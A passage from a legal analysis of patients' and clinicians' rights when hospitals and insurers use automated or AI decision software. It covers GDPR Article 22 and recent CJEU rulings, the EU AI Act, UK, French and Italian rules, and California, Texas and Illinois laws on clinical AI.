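Hospitals don't usually rely on explicit consent to process health data. They rely on Article 9(2)(h) of the GDPR, which permits the processing needed for diagnosis and care, but Article 22(4) does not accept that ground for automated decisions. Without a patient's explicit consent, a hospital may therefore be allowed to store her scan and show it to a radiologist, but not to let software alone decide what the scan means.

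Under the GDPR, consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and a patient's agreement to an eye examination does not amount to explicit consent to an automated diagnosis. Van Kolfschooten doubts that patients are really free to refuse, because they depend on the people asking for consent and often need the treatment. Doctors are expected under medical law to discuss the alternatives, but the GDPR does not require hospitals to have alternatives available.

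Under Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, such decisions should not concern a child. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding. If a court took this one literally, it could count against insulin pumps that children use safely, even though the rule is meant to protect children.

### What the patient can demand afterwards

When a hospital relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) entitles the patient at least to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, the article requires only "suitable measures", but the CJEU held that these must include the same three rights.

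These rights allow patients to obtain human review, but not to opt out by insisting that a person decide instead of the software. Van Kolfschooten points out that review may come too late, for example after an autonomous robot has made the wrong incision. She also considers the right to express a view weak because nothing obliges the reviewer to act on it. The right to contest a decision does not guarantee that a person is involved either.

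Article 22 of the GDPR works as an opt-out only when the hospital needs the patient's consent. If she withholds it, the hospital cannot let the software decide alone. If a statute authorises the decision, her refusal does not prevent this unless the statute says so. When the hospital processes her data as a public task, she may be able to object under Article 21 for reasons particular to her situation. The hospital can continue if it shows compelling grounds that outweigh her interests.

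Patients can exercise these rights only if they know that software made the decision. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about solely automated decisions within Article 22 and to give them meaningful information about the logic involved. It has no equally clear rule for software that only advises a doctor. Van Kolfschooten considers it uncertain whether patients' ordinary right to medical information covers its use.

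### When a score is itself the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it described the method only in broad terms and withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decision, because its clients decided whom to lend to.

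The CJEU held that calculating the credit score was already an automated decision under Article 22, even though the bank acted later, because the score played a determining role and significantly affected the applicant. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

The court reasoned mainly that people would be left without protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. A company could also avoid Article 22 by selling scores and leaving the final decision to someone else.

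A similar situation could arise in medicine if a company calculates a patient's risk and sends it to a hospital or insurer. The American NarxCare score is a close match because its maker does not fully disclose the inputs and clinicians risk liability if they prescribe against it. But the SCHUFA ruling treats a score as a decision only where others "draw strongly" on it, and the evidence in that case was unusually clear.

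### The right to an explanation after Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The CJEU dealt more fully with the explanation of automated decisions in its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling of 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit too weak. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, the firm that carried out the assessment, to explain it under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision.

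The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that telling a person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

A company cannot refuse to give an explanation simply by calling its method a trade secret. If it believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's. National law cannot decide in advance that the company's interests prevail.

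An explanation of this kind could be more useful to a patient than the program's code. She might learn that the software assigned her a low risk because her record contained no family history of heart disease. If her father died of a heart attack at fifty, she would then know what to correct. But an accurate explanation may still not show that the score was medically sound, because a program can follow its procedure exactly and use a poor predictor.

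### A triage score that the doctor almost always follows

Suppose an emergency department uses software to sort patients into urgent and non-urgent cases. A doctor reviews each category and agrees with the software 99% of the time. The software classes a man with chest pain as non-urgent, the doctor agrees, and the man waits four hours.

A wait of that length can significantly affect someone who may be having a heart attack, so the dispute would be about whether the decision was solely automated. One argument that it was, based on SCHUFA, is that the score itself was the decision because the doctor relied on it so heavily. The other is that the doctor's confirmation was the decision but her involvement was not meaningful.

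A hospital could answer that SCHUFA involved three parties, and that the court was worried about the gap between the company that held the information and the bank that had the power to decide. A hospital that runs its own triage software holds the information and also decides. The distinction is reasonable, but it does not rebut the argument that the doctor merely signed, and it is less convincing if an outside company calculates the score and keeps the method secret.

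As with override rates, the 99% agreement rate does not settle the matter by itself. Suppose that the software is right in 95% of cases, that the doctor alone would be right in 90%, and that their errors are independent. They would then agree in

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86,

or 86% of cases. Agreement of 99% would suggest that the doctor often adopts the software's answer. But errors are rarely independent, because both find the same cases easy, so the expected agreement could be well above 86%. If doctors who judge a sample of patients first then change many of their answers to match the score, it is probably determining the outcome.

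If the triage decision falls under Article 22, the hospital cannot easily rely on explicit consent, because a frightened patient who needs immediate care is hardly free to refuse and an unconscious one cannot answer. A contract would not satisfy the condition for health data. Without a law that authorises automated triage in the public interest, the practice would be unlawful. The practical solution is to have a nurse or doctor properly assess each patient, using the score as one piece of information among others.

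The patient could also ask for an explanation. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the hospital might have to tell him that a slightly higher heart rate would have moved him into the urgent group. But the GDPR normally gives organisations a month to reply, so the explanation would help him complain but not shorten his wait. If the doctor's involvement was meaningful and the score was not itself the decision, the patient could still ask for his personal data, but Article 15(1)(h) would not clearly entitle him to the logic behind the score.

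### Does a clinician's involvement take medical AI outside Article 22?

Much medical software only advises, and there is a strong argument that Article 22 does not cover it, because the article applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A doctor who receives a suggested diagnosis can examine the patient, reject the suggestion and take responsibility for the result. Banks may refuse nearly everyone with a low credit score, but clinicians do not necessarily follow software. For example, reviewers overturned many of the discharges proposed by the skin cancer program DERM.

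Van Kolfschooten accepts that this argument may succeed for software that assists a doctor. She replies that doctors may have little freedom to disagree in practice, because of automation bias, opaque software and fear of legal liability. She also relies on the opinion that the court's Advocate General, an independent adviser, gave in SCHUFA. As she reads it, a decision can still be based on automated processing when a person takes the final step, if the software's influence was decisive.

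She proposes a "health-conformant" reading of Article 22, which interprets its words in light of the values behind patients' rights, such as autonomy and physical integrity. Under this reading, courts would ask what the clinician actually contributed. It would allow automated medical decisions, with conditions, and she hopes it will eventually lead to a separate EU right for patients. No court has to adopt it, and she concedes that the court said little about the word "solely" in SCHUFA, because nobody disputed that the company's scoring was automated.

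The two positions differ more for some uses than for others. Under both, a radiologist who reads every mammogram, with software marking suspicious areas, makes the decision, while a primary care doctor who passes on the result of autonomous retinal screening does not, because she cannot read the photograph. An insulin pump also acts alone, but a patient who chooses it after a proper explanation could give explicit consent and can return to manual control. Cases are harder when a competent clinician could disagree with the software but rarely has time to. For these, van Kolfschooten's approach seems right to consider how the clinic works rather than who signed, but it is harder to apply because patients seldom know how long the doctor spent on their case or how often the doctor overrides the software.

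### The AI Act's right to explanation

One right in the EU's AI Act could help such patients. Under Article 86, a person can ask the organisation using certain high-risk systems to explain the role the system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal effects or significantly affect the person in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It need not be solely automated, so the right can still apply when a doctor is involved.

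Article 86 covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, except one unrelated to medicine. Most medical AI is high-risk under the separate rule for devices. Van Kolfschooten therefore describes AI medical devices as excluded. This is correct for software that is high-risk only because it is a device, such as a program that reads mammograms.

But Annex III also lists emergency patient triage systems, systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for health services, and systems that set health insurance prices. Article 86 does not exclude triage systems that are also medical devices. As worded, it would let the man with chest pain ask for an explanation of the score's role even if the doctor made the final decision, but it would not give that right to a woman whose mammogram the software misread.

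Courts are unlikely to test this reading soon, because the duties for Annex III systems do not yet apply. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, as the GDPR does for solely automated decisions. It gives the patient only a right to an explanation, so the patient cannot use it to refuse the software or obtain a new decision.

### The proposed changes to Article 22

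In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package separate from the AI amendments that became law in July 2026. Article 22 currently opens with a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The proposed version would instead allow decisions with significant effects to be based solely on automated processing, but only under the three existing exceptions.

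EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, likewise warned that the Commission wanted to make automated decisions easier. The rewording alone would change less than these objections suggest, because a rule that permits automated decisions "only where" certain conditions are met still forbids them in all other cases. It would matter mainly in borderline cases, where courts might interpret the exceptions more generously if the text no longer began with a right.

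The more concrete change concerns the contract exception, which a company can rely on only if it shows that the automated decision is necessary. Under the Commission's proposal, a decision could count as necessary even if a person could have made it. An online lender could then automate its refusals without showing that human review was impracticable. This matters much less for medical decisions, because the Commission left the condition for health data in place. An online clinic would still need explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

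The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, resisted the rewording early. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a Council text that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. In April, *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), a pro-automation lobbying letter in the German parliament's register, complained that the Council's second text was practically the same as the current law. A third text, which the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in May, restores the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, keeps the right to human intervention, and repeats the condition for health data.

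The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The full text is document ST-14756-2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* lists the position's main changes to the GDPR, which concern pseudonymised data, AI training and biometric verification. It does not mention Article 22. The Council's June *Guidance for further work* (2026) did not treat the article as an open issue either. The May wording is therefore a good guide to what the governments want, although anyone drafting a policy should check it against the October document.

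| Version | Basic rule | Health data | Likely effect on medical decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Article 22 | A right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with three exceptions | Explicit consent or substantial public interest | Prohibits many fully automated decisions without one of these |
| Commission's proposal | Such decisions allowed only under the same three exceptions, with a looser test for contracts | Unchanged | Small, because the condition for health data remains |
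| Council's May 2026 text | Restores the right, with three exceptions | Unchanged | Little or none |

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Germany objected to cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, not to the provisions on automated decisions. Negotiations between the Council, the Parliament and the Commission can begin only when the Parliament has agreed its own position, and they had not begun by 23 November, according to Duball's *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (2026). The responsible commissioner, Michael McGrath, hoped for the Parliament's position in the first quarter of 2027, but an adviser to a member of the Parliament expected the work to continue past February. EU leaders had asked for agreement by the end of 2026, which no longer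 looks achievable. Until a new law takes effect, hospitals must follow the current Article 22.

### The United Kingdom's replacement rules

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. Article 22 generally prohibited significant decisions made by software alone. For most personal data, the new articles allow them if the organisation has an ordinary legal basis for using the data and provides safeguards. The only exception is for decisions that rely on a new legal basis called "recognised legitimate interests".

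Health data remain under a stricter rule. Software alone may make a significant decision based even partly on such data in only two cases. In the first, the person has explicitly consented to the processing of all the personal data used in the decision. In the second, the decision is necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, and the processing also serves a substantial public interest. These conditions are close to the EU's, and as in the EU, the legal ground that hospitals normally use for providing care is not enough.

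Both rules can apply within a single service. A clinic's software might allocate appointments under the looser rule if it uses only postcode and time of request, but the stricter rule applies to any significant decision that also takes the patient's diagnosis into account. Refusing to book someone with a suspected cancer would probably be significant, while moving a routine appointment by a day probably would not.

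The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. This makes it harder to avoid the rules by having a doctor simply sign off on an automated result, but the Act does not treat the score itself as a decision. British courts may take SCHUFA into account but are not bound by it, so a British patient might have to argue that the doctor's involvement was not meaningful. The government can also use secondary legislation to specify what counts as meaningful involvement. It could require more of reviewers, or accept a brief check that European authorities would reject.

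Whenever software alone makes a significant decision, the organisation must have safeguards that give the person information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. As under the GDPR, most of these rights apply after the decision has been made.

When a hospital in England uses DERM, the photograph of a suspicious lesion is health data, and a discharge from the urgent cancer pathway is probably a significant decision. If no dermatologist reviews the discharge, the hospital needs explicit consent or a suitable law. NHS England's advice to get informed consent before using DERM therefore has a legal purpose as well as an ethical one. But a patient who agrees to have her lesion photographed has not necessarily agreed to let software discharge her. The hospital should ask for her consent to that specifically, and send her to a dermatologist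 if she refuses.

In England, the NHS's national data opt-out restricts the use of confidential patient information for research and planning. It does not apply to a patient's own care, so it would not stop software from reading her scan, although patients who have opted out may think it would.

### Duties specific to health care in France and Italy

Some countries have added rules that apply to medicine whether or not a decision is solely automated. France did so in its bioethics law of August 2021, which inserted Article L. 4001-3 into the public health code. The article covers medical devices whose algorithms learned from large datasets. A health professional who decides to use one for prevention, diagnosis or treatment must make sure the patient has been informed of its use and is told of any resulting interpretation. Professionals must have access to the patient data the software used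 and to its results. Developers must make sure users can understand how the software works.

The principle behind this French article is known as the "human guarantee". Its supporters also propose panels of clinicians, engineers and patients to regularly re-examine a sample of a system's decisions. The article itself requires less. It entitles patients to information even when a doctor makes the final decision, which fills a gap in Article 22, but not to refuse the software or have a second doctor review the result. It does not cover programs that follow rules written by people.

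Italy went further in Law 132 of 2025, which came into force that October. Under Article 7, AI may support prevention, diagnosis and the choice of treatment, but the decision always remains with medical practitioners. Patients have a right to know that AI is in use. The systems must be reliable, and those responsible must check and update them regularly to reduce errors. AI may not use discriminatory criteria to determine access to care.

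Unlike the GDPR, the Italian rule has no exception for consent. Read literally, it would prevent software from clearing a retinal photograph on its own, even if the patient preferred that to a six-month wait. An insulin pump fits the rule more easily because a doctor sets the treatment and its limits before the pump makes any adjustments. Italian courts could similarly treat a doctor's decision to use screening software, under a protocol that she supervises, as the medical decision. By its own terms, the law also adds no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the EU's AI Act, which could support this interpretation.

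Article 7 does not specify how much thought the practitioner must give to a decision. A doctor who approves two hundred results an hour could claim to have made every decision personally. The patient would then have to argue under Article 22 that no human had meaningfully decided.

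## Patients' and clinicians' rights over clinical AI in the United States

The United States has no national counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR. Patients' rights when a hospital or clinic uses AI depend mainly on state law, which provides four types of protection. Disclosure rules entitle patients to know that AI was used. Consent rules prohibit its use until the patient agrees, while opt-out rules allow it unless the patient objects. Review rules require a qualified professional to check or approve the output.

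The table lists the main state rules on clinical care. Separate laws govern insurers, and Utah has waived some of its rules for prescription renewals.

| Kind of rule | State and law | What it requires | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | California, AB 3030 | A disclaimer on AI-generated messages about a patient's health, unless a clinician reviewed them | 1 January 2025 |
| Disclosure | Texas, SB 1188 | Practitioners tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis | 1 September 2025 |
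| Disclosure | Texas, HB 149 | Providers disclose AI used in treatment, normally by the first day of treatment | 1 January 2026 |
| Consent | Illinois, HB 1806 | Written notice and consent before a therapist uses AI on recorded or transcribed sessions | August 2025 |
| Professional review | Illinois, HB 1806 | A licensed professional approves AI-generated treatment plans in therapy | August 2025 |
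| Professional review | Texas, SB 1188 | The practitioner reviews records that AI created | 1 September 2025 |
| Professional review | California, AB 1979 | Clinicians keep "the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" | 1 January 2027 |
| Opt-out | California, privacy regulations | Businesses let people refuse automated decisions about access to health care, with wide exemptions | 1 January 2027 |

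The list is not complete. Diaz (2026), in *13 state healthcare AI laws to know*, also includes Rhode Island.

### Disclosure in California and Texas

California's disclosure law applies when a clinic uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. The message must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. The law does not cover diagnoses. According to GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026), it exempts any message that a licensed provider has "read and reviewed". The exemption makes sense if the provider checks the message as carefully as one she wrote herself. But the law sets no standard for the review, so a nurse could approve forty drafts in ten minutes and none of them would need a disclaimer.

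No similar rule covers software that reads a scan. California's Medical Practice Act does not require physicians to tell patients that they use AI, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). If software reads a woman's chest scan and a chatbot emails her the result, California law entitles her to know only about the chatbot.

In Texas, SB 1188 requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, including when the AI recommends a diagnosis or treatment based on the medical record. HB 149 requires disclosure for treatment more generally and lets providers delay it in an emergency. However, HB 149 describes the disclosure as telling people that they are interacting with an AI system, which fits a chatbot better than a program running in the background.

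Neither Texas law lets the patient refuse the software. SB 1188 also does not prescribe the form of the notice, so a clinic might try to comply with a sentence in its admission papers. The patient would then learn that her doctors sometimes use AI, but not that it read this scan.

### Consent and review in therapy

Illinois regulates AI more strictly in therapy than in the rest of medicine because the conversation is the treatment, and software that talks to the client takes over the therapist's work. The Illinois law bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions, holding therapeutic conversations with clients or detecting their emotions. AI may draft recommendations and treatment plans if a licensed professional reviews and approves them. Therapists can use it for scheduling and billing without asking the client.

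California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 903, by 40 votes to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). The bill took its name, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, from the Illinois law but was less strict. It would have let AI talk with patients if a professional reviewed and approved it, or without that approval if the FDA had authorised it for that use and it complied with federal health privacy law.

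SB 903 would also have required consent before AI recorded or transcribed a therapy session or a screening interview. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), the patient had to agree explicitly, knowing the tool's purpose, and could withdraw consent later. Accepting general terms of use did not count. A patient who refused would not "surrender any of their rights to care", so her therapist would have had to see her anyway and take notes by hand. Of all the rules discussed here, this one came closest to letting patients refuse without losing anything, although it applied only to recording and transcription.

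Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected in his veto message to the breadth of the restrictions, including the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening determinations. The bill would have allowed AI to score a standard questionnaire and pass the score to a professional, but not to decide by itself how urgently someone needed care.

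The governor's objection has some merit, because a clinic that screens thousands of people might spend many hours confirming obvious results. But when software wrongly clears a suicidal patient, the harm can be severe and nobody may notice the error in time. The bill could have addressed the objection by requiring approval for only some results and an audit of people the software had cleared. The objection also doesn't apply to consent to recording, but a California governor cannot sign only part of a bill like this, so the consent rule failed with the rest. Both votes were well above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but overrides are rare.

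### California's opt-out and its exemptions

From 1 January 2027, regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act will let people opt out of some automated decisions to provide or deny certain important services, including health care. This appears to be the right that American patients otherwise lack.

The rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision, so just clicking "approve" would not be enough. If a doctor reviews the software's advice in this way, the patient has no right under these rules to opt out of its use.

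A business also does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal the decision to a qualified human reviewer who can overturn it. People then cannot refuse the use of the software beforehand.

The exemptions for medical information narrow the right much further. The privacy act does not cover medical information governed by the state's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, or health information that hospitals, clinics and their contractors hold under the federal privacy law, HIPAA. It also applies only to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, and most American hospitals are nonprofit or public. A hospital patient who wants a radiologist to read her scan without software can therefore rarely use this opt-out. It is more likely to help someone whom a wellness company rejects based on fitness tracker data.

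AB 1979, a California law passed in 2026, may narrow the opt-out again. It brings businesses that offer health care chatbots under the state's medical confidentiality law, which restricts what they can do with a user's medical information. But it may also move that information into the exemption, where the opt-out would not apply.

Since 2023, Virginia's privacy law has let people opt out of profiling used for significant decisions, including decisions about health care services, but it exempts organisations covered by HIPAA. Legislators generally wrote such exemptions to avoid regulating medical privacy twice. HIPAA, however, contains no right to refuse an automated decision, so people cannot opt out under either law when an exempt organisation makes the decision.

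### What clinicians gained from AB 1979 and SB 503

On the day he vetoed SB 903, Newsom signed two bills on clinical AI and vetoed another. Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions won seven of their nine AI bills that year, and that the two they lost would have protected health care workers.

AB 1979 covers software that aids decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. Health facilities and physicians' offices must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed professionals can still use their own judgement when such software informs a patient's care. They may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one.

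The bill became weaker as it moved through the legislature. The successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show four stages:

1. A ban on using AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgement.
2. A narrower ban on using AI to replace that judgement.
3. A duty to ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on the software's output, and that a professional exercises independent judgement when approving a decision based on it.
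4. The final duty to take reasonable steps so that professionals retain the ability to exercise judgement.

The most important change is from exercising judgement to retaining the ability to exercise it. If a hospital gave its doctors an override button and enough time to use it, but one doctor accepted every output unread, the hospital would have broken the law under the third version but probably not under the final one. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presented the change as letting doctors make the final call, but the law does not require them to exercise judgement when they make it.

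The duty could still help a doctor whose hospital gives her no real choice. If a manager forbids overrides, she can argue that she has lost the ability the law protects. She could make the same argument about a caseload that leaves her ten seconds per patient. But the law does not mention workload, and a court would have to decide whether reasonable steps include hiring more staff.

The ban on independent clinical functions partly restates existing law. The Medical Board of California notes that only a licensed natural person may practise medicine in the state, which includes diagnosing and treating patients. A service like Utah's, in which software eventually renews prescriptions by itself, would therefore be very hard to run lawfully in California.

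The status of autonomous retinal screening is less clear, because AB 1979 contains no express exception for FDA-authorised devices. A clinic could argue that the software performs a test, like a laboratory machine, and that the primary care doctor makes the diagnosis when she acts on the result. However, that doctor usually cannot read the retinal photograph herself. If a licensing board rejected the clinic's argument, patients with no eye doctor nearby could lose their screening.

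AB 1979 gives patients little that they can enforce themselves. It gives the medical boards jurisdiction over physicians who violate it, and lets licensing boards seek a court order when a violation amounts to unlicensed practice. It creates no new right for patients to sue or to demand that a doctor reconsider their cases.

SB 503 requires developers and the facilities that use their software to make reasonable efforts to identify programs with a foreseeable risk of harming people because of a protected characteristic. Developers must try to reduce that risk, and they must give facilities documents that summarise the training data, explain how the program was tested, and recommend how to monitor it. Facilities must monitor these programs regularly and take proportionate steps against bias.

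These documents would help a clinician judge whether a recommendation suits her patient. A dermatologist, for example, could learn that the data included few people with dark skin. But the law gives the documents to the clinician's employer, and does not require the employer to show them to her or the patient.

### The vetoed protection for clinicians who override software

AB 2575 was meant to protect clinicians who disagree with the software. Its final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on, the output". A hospital could not have justified punishing a worker by citing a policy that forbade overrides. The worker could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner, who could issue citations and order temporary relief.

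Hospitals feared that California's AB 2575 would shield bad decisions. In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575 rage against the machine*, David Simon of the California Hospital Association said that a clinician who harmed a patient by overriding AI would be insulated from remedial action. A coalition warned, in a letter published by the association, of "unrestrained authority" to override AI without review. Assembly member Liz Ortega, who wrote the bill, replied that nurses and other providers would still have to meet the standard of care.

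The final text supports Ortega. It left that duty in place, along with the duty to follow other hospital policies. The word "solely" would have let a hospital discipline a nurse whose override was careless. It would also have made the protection hard to use, since an employer can usually point to a second reason for the discipline.

According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, Newsom objected in his veto message that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards beyond the office's expertise. The bill stated that the commissioner need not determine whether a worker had met the standard of care, but this would not have removed the difficulty entirely. If a hospital said it dismissed a nurse for poor care and she said it was for overriding a sepsis alert, the commissioner could hardly tell which was true without considering whether the override was reasonable. A licensing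 board or a panel of clinicians could have advised on that question, so the objection is a better reason to change who decides than to have no protection.

The veto of AB 2575 also stopped a change in liability that, according to Nonalgorithmic, the governor did not discuss in the veto message. California already bars defendants from arguing that AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill would also have barred them from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the software was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the chain of responsibility.

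Suppose a program rates a patient with sepsis as low-risk, a nurse does not override the rating, and the patient dies. Without the bill, the manufacturer can still try to argue that the nurse's failure relieves it of responsibility, though a court may reject this because her reliance on the program was foreseeable. Under the bill, the manufacturer could have shown that she was partly at fault, or that it had given clear warnings, but it could not have argued that her failure relieved it of all responsibility. This would have reduced the risk of making the nurse a "moral crumple zone".

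According to CalMatters (2026), an earlier version of the bill would also have let clinicians request an inventory of the clinical decision software their employer used and a summary of how each program produced its outputs. The legislature removed this provision before the final vote. The rules for informing patients disappeared even earlier. In March, the California Nurses Association's *A.B. 2575* (2026) described rules for informing both patients and workers about AI, but by May the association mentioned only workers.

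California clinicians therefore have a law that protects their ability to judge, but no specific protection if an employer punishes them for using it. They can still rely on general employment law and their professional duties. But Poland's employment service showed that people with the formal power to change a result may rarely use it if they expect trouble for doing so.

### Whether informed consent already requires disclosure

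Where no statute requires disclosure, a patient might rely on the older law of informed consent, under which a doctor who fails to disclose an important fact before treatment can be liable for the harm that follows. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington held that doctors must disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant in deciding about treatment. Some states instead require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would disclose.

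In *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, Rodriguez (2026) argues that the reasonable-patient standard covers AI because patients care who makes a medical judgement as well as what its risks are. Courts already treat the decision-maker's identity as relevant when one surgeon replaces another, when a trainee takes part, or when a hospital sends a scan elsewhere to be read. Software can have a similar role in radiology. It changes the order in which radiologists see scans, marks suspected abnormalities and shapes their first impression, all without the patient's knowledge.

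Rodriguez proposes that doctors acknowledge AI when it goes beyond a background role and meaningfully contributes to a diagnosis or treatment decision. They would not have to explain how the software works. The purpose is to let patients know who or what exercised authority over their care, so the proposal would not give them a right to veto the AI or choose a human-only alternative.

These limits make the proposal easier to adopt but weaken its legal basis. Under *Canterbury*, a fact matters because it could affect the patient's decision. If every hospital nearby uses the same software and none offers an alternative, knowing about it may not give her any more options. To win damages, she would normally also have to show that a reasonable patient would have refused the treatment if told, and that the undisclosed risk injured her. Rodriguez could reply that a patient who knows about the software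 can seek a second opinion, go elsewhere or ask her doctor whether he looked at the images himself, which is true for a planned scan but not in an emergency.

Another objection is that doctors do not normally disclose their tools, and nobody expects them to mention a risk calculator or the machine that analyzed a blood sample. It is hard to say when software becomes more than a tool. If almost every scan involves AI, hospitals will probably add a standard sentence to the consent form, and patients will stop noticing it.

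The statutes also count against the argument. Texas and California would have had less reason to write specific disclosure rules if informed consent already required disclosure, although legislatures sometimes restate a duty to make it clearer. Rodriguez opens with a patient whose doctor never mentions the algorithm that ruled out her cancer, and assumes that current law did not require anyone to tell her. The note is better understood as a case for extending the doctrine than as a description of what courts now require.

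The case for extending informed consent to the use of AI is good when no competent person checks the output, as in autonomous retinal screening, because the patient would otherwise believe that a doctor had made the diagnosis. It is also good when the doctor knows that the software performs worse for patients like the one being treated, because that is a medical risk, which informed consent has always covered. The case is much weaker when a radiologist reads the whole scan and the software only marks areas for a second look.

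### Federal duties and the effort to override state laws

Federal law gives patients no general right to know about clinical AI, to refuse it or to have a person review its output. But Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal funds, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 503* (2025) explains. Section 1557 covers nearly every hospital.

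A 2024 federal regulation applied section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act to software and other tools that support patient care decisions. Since May 2025, it has required providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use protected characteristics, such as race, as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The California Hospital Association objected in its *Bill Tracker* that an earlier version of SB 503 duplicated this duty. The signed version goes further than the federal rule because it covers harmful effects regardless of a tool's inputs and also places duties on developers. A program that never uses race can still underestimate a group's needs if it relies on past health spending, which is low for people who cannot get care. Federal administrations rewrote the section 1557 rules in 2020 and 2024, so hospitals should check the current text.

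The Trump administration wants a single national policy in place of differing state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed officials to identify state laws they considered too burdensome, use some federal broadband funding to pressure the states that had them, and draft a bill for Congress that would override those laws.

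An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Only Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling can override one, and Congress has not passed a general law overriding state rules on AI. Hospitals must therefore still comply with the laws in California, Texas and Illinois. If Congress does pass such a law, its effect on state rules will depend on its wording. A ban on state laws that regulate AI developers might remove SB 503's documentation duties but still let states decide what the doctors they license must tell patients.

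The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 already bar states from imposing requirements on a device that differ from or add to federal ones. The Supreme Court has enforced this limit firmly for devices that went through the FDA's most demanding review, but much less for those the agency cleared as similar to existing products, which is how most medical AI reaches the market. Rules about how clinicians use a device are also easier to defend than rules about its design, because states have traditionally regulated the practice of medicine. A manufacturer of autonomous screening software could still argue that AB 1979 forbids the use the FDA authorised. Whether that argument succeeds may depend on which kind of FDA review the product received.

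## Human review when insurers use algorithms to deny coverage

State laws on clinical AI mostly regulate the people who treat patients. Insurers don't treat patients, but a patient who can't afford a scan won't get it if her insurer refuses to pay. Her doctor's freedom to override the hospital's software doesn't help her when the insurer used its own software to deny coverage.

### How a request becomes a refusal

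An American insurer can refuse to pay before, during or after treatment. In prior authorization, the doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment in advance. In a continued stay review, the insurer decides whether to keep paying for a patient in a facility. In claims review, it decides whether to pay for care the patient has already had.

The sixty-year-old woman's doctor ordered a more detailed chest scan, and the clinic sent the insurer her diagnosis and notes. In the usual process, software compares these records with the insurer's criteria and may approve the scan at once. If it doesn't, a nurse or similar reviewer examines the request and can ask for more documents. One of the insurer's own physicians, usually called a medical director, is supposed to make any refusal on medical grounds. The patient or her doctor can appeal a refusal. In this woman's case, an employee confirmed the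 software's recommendation with a click, so no physician considered the request before the insurer refused it.

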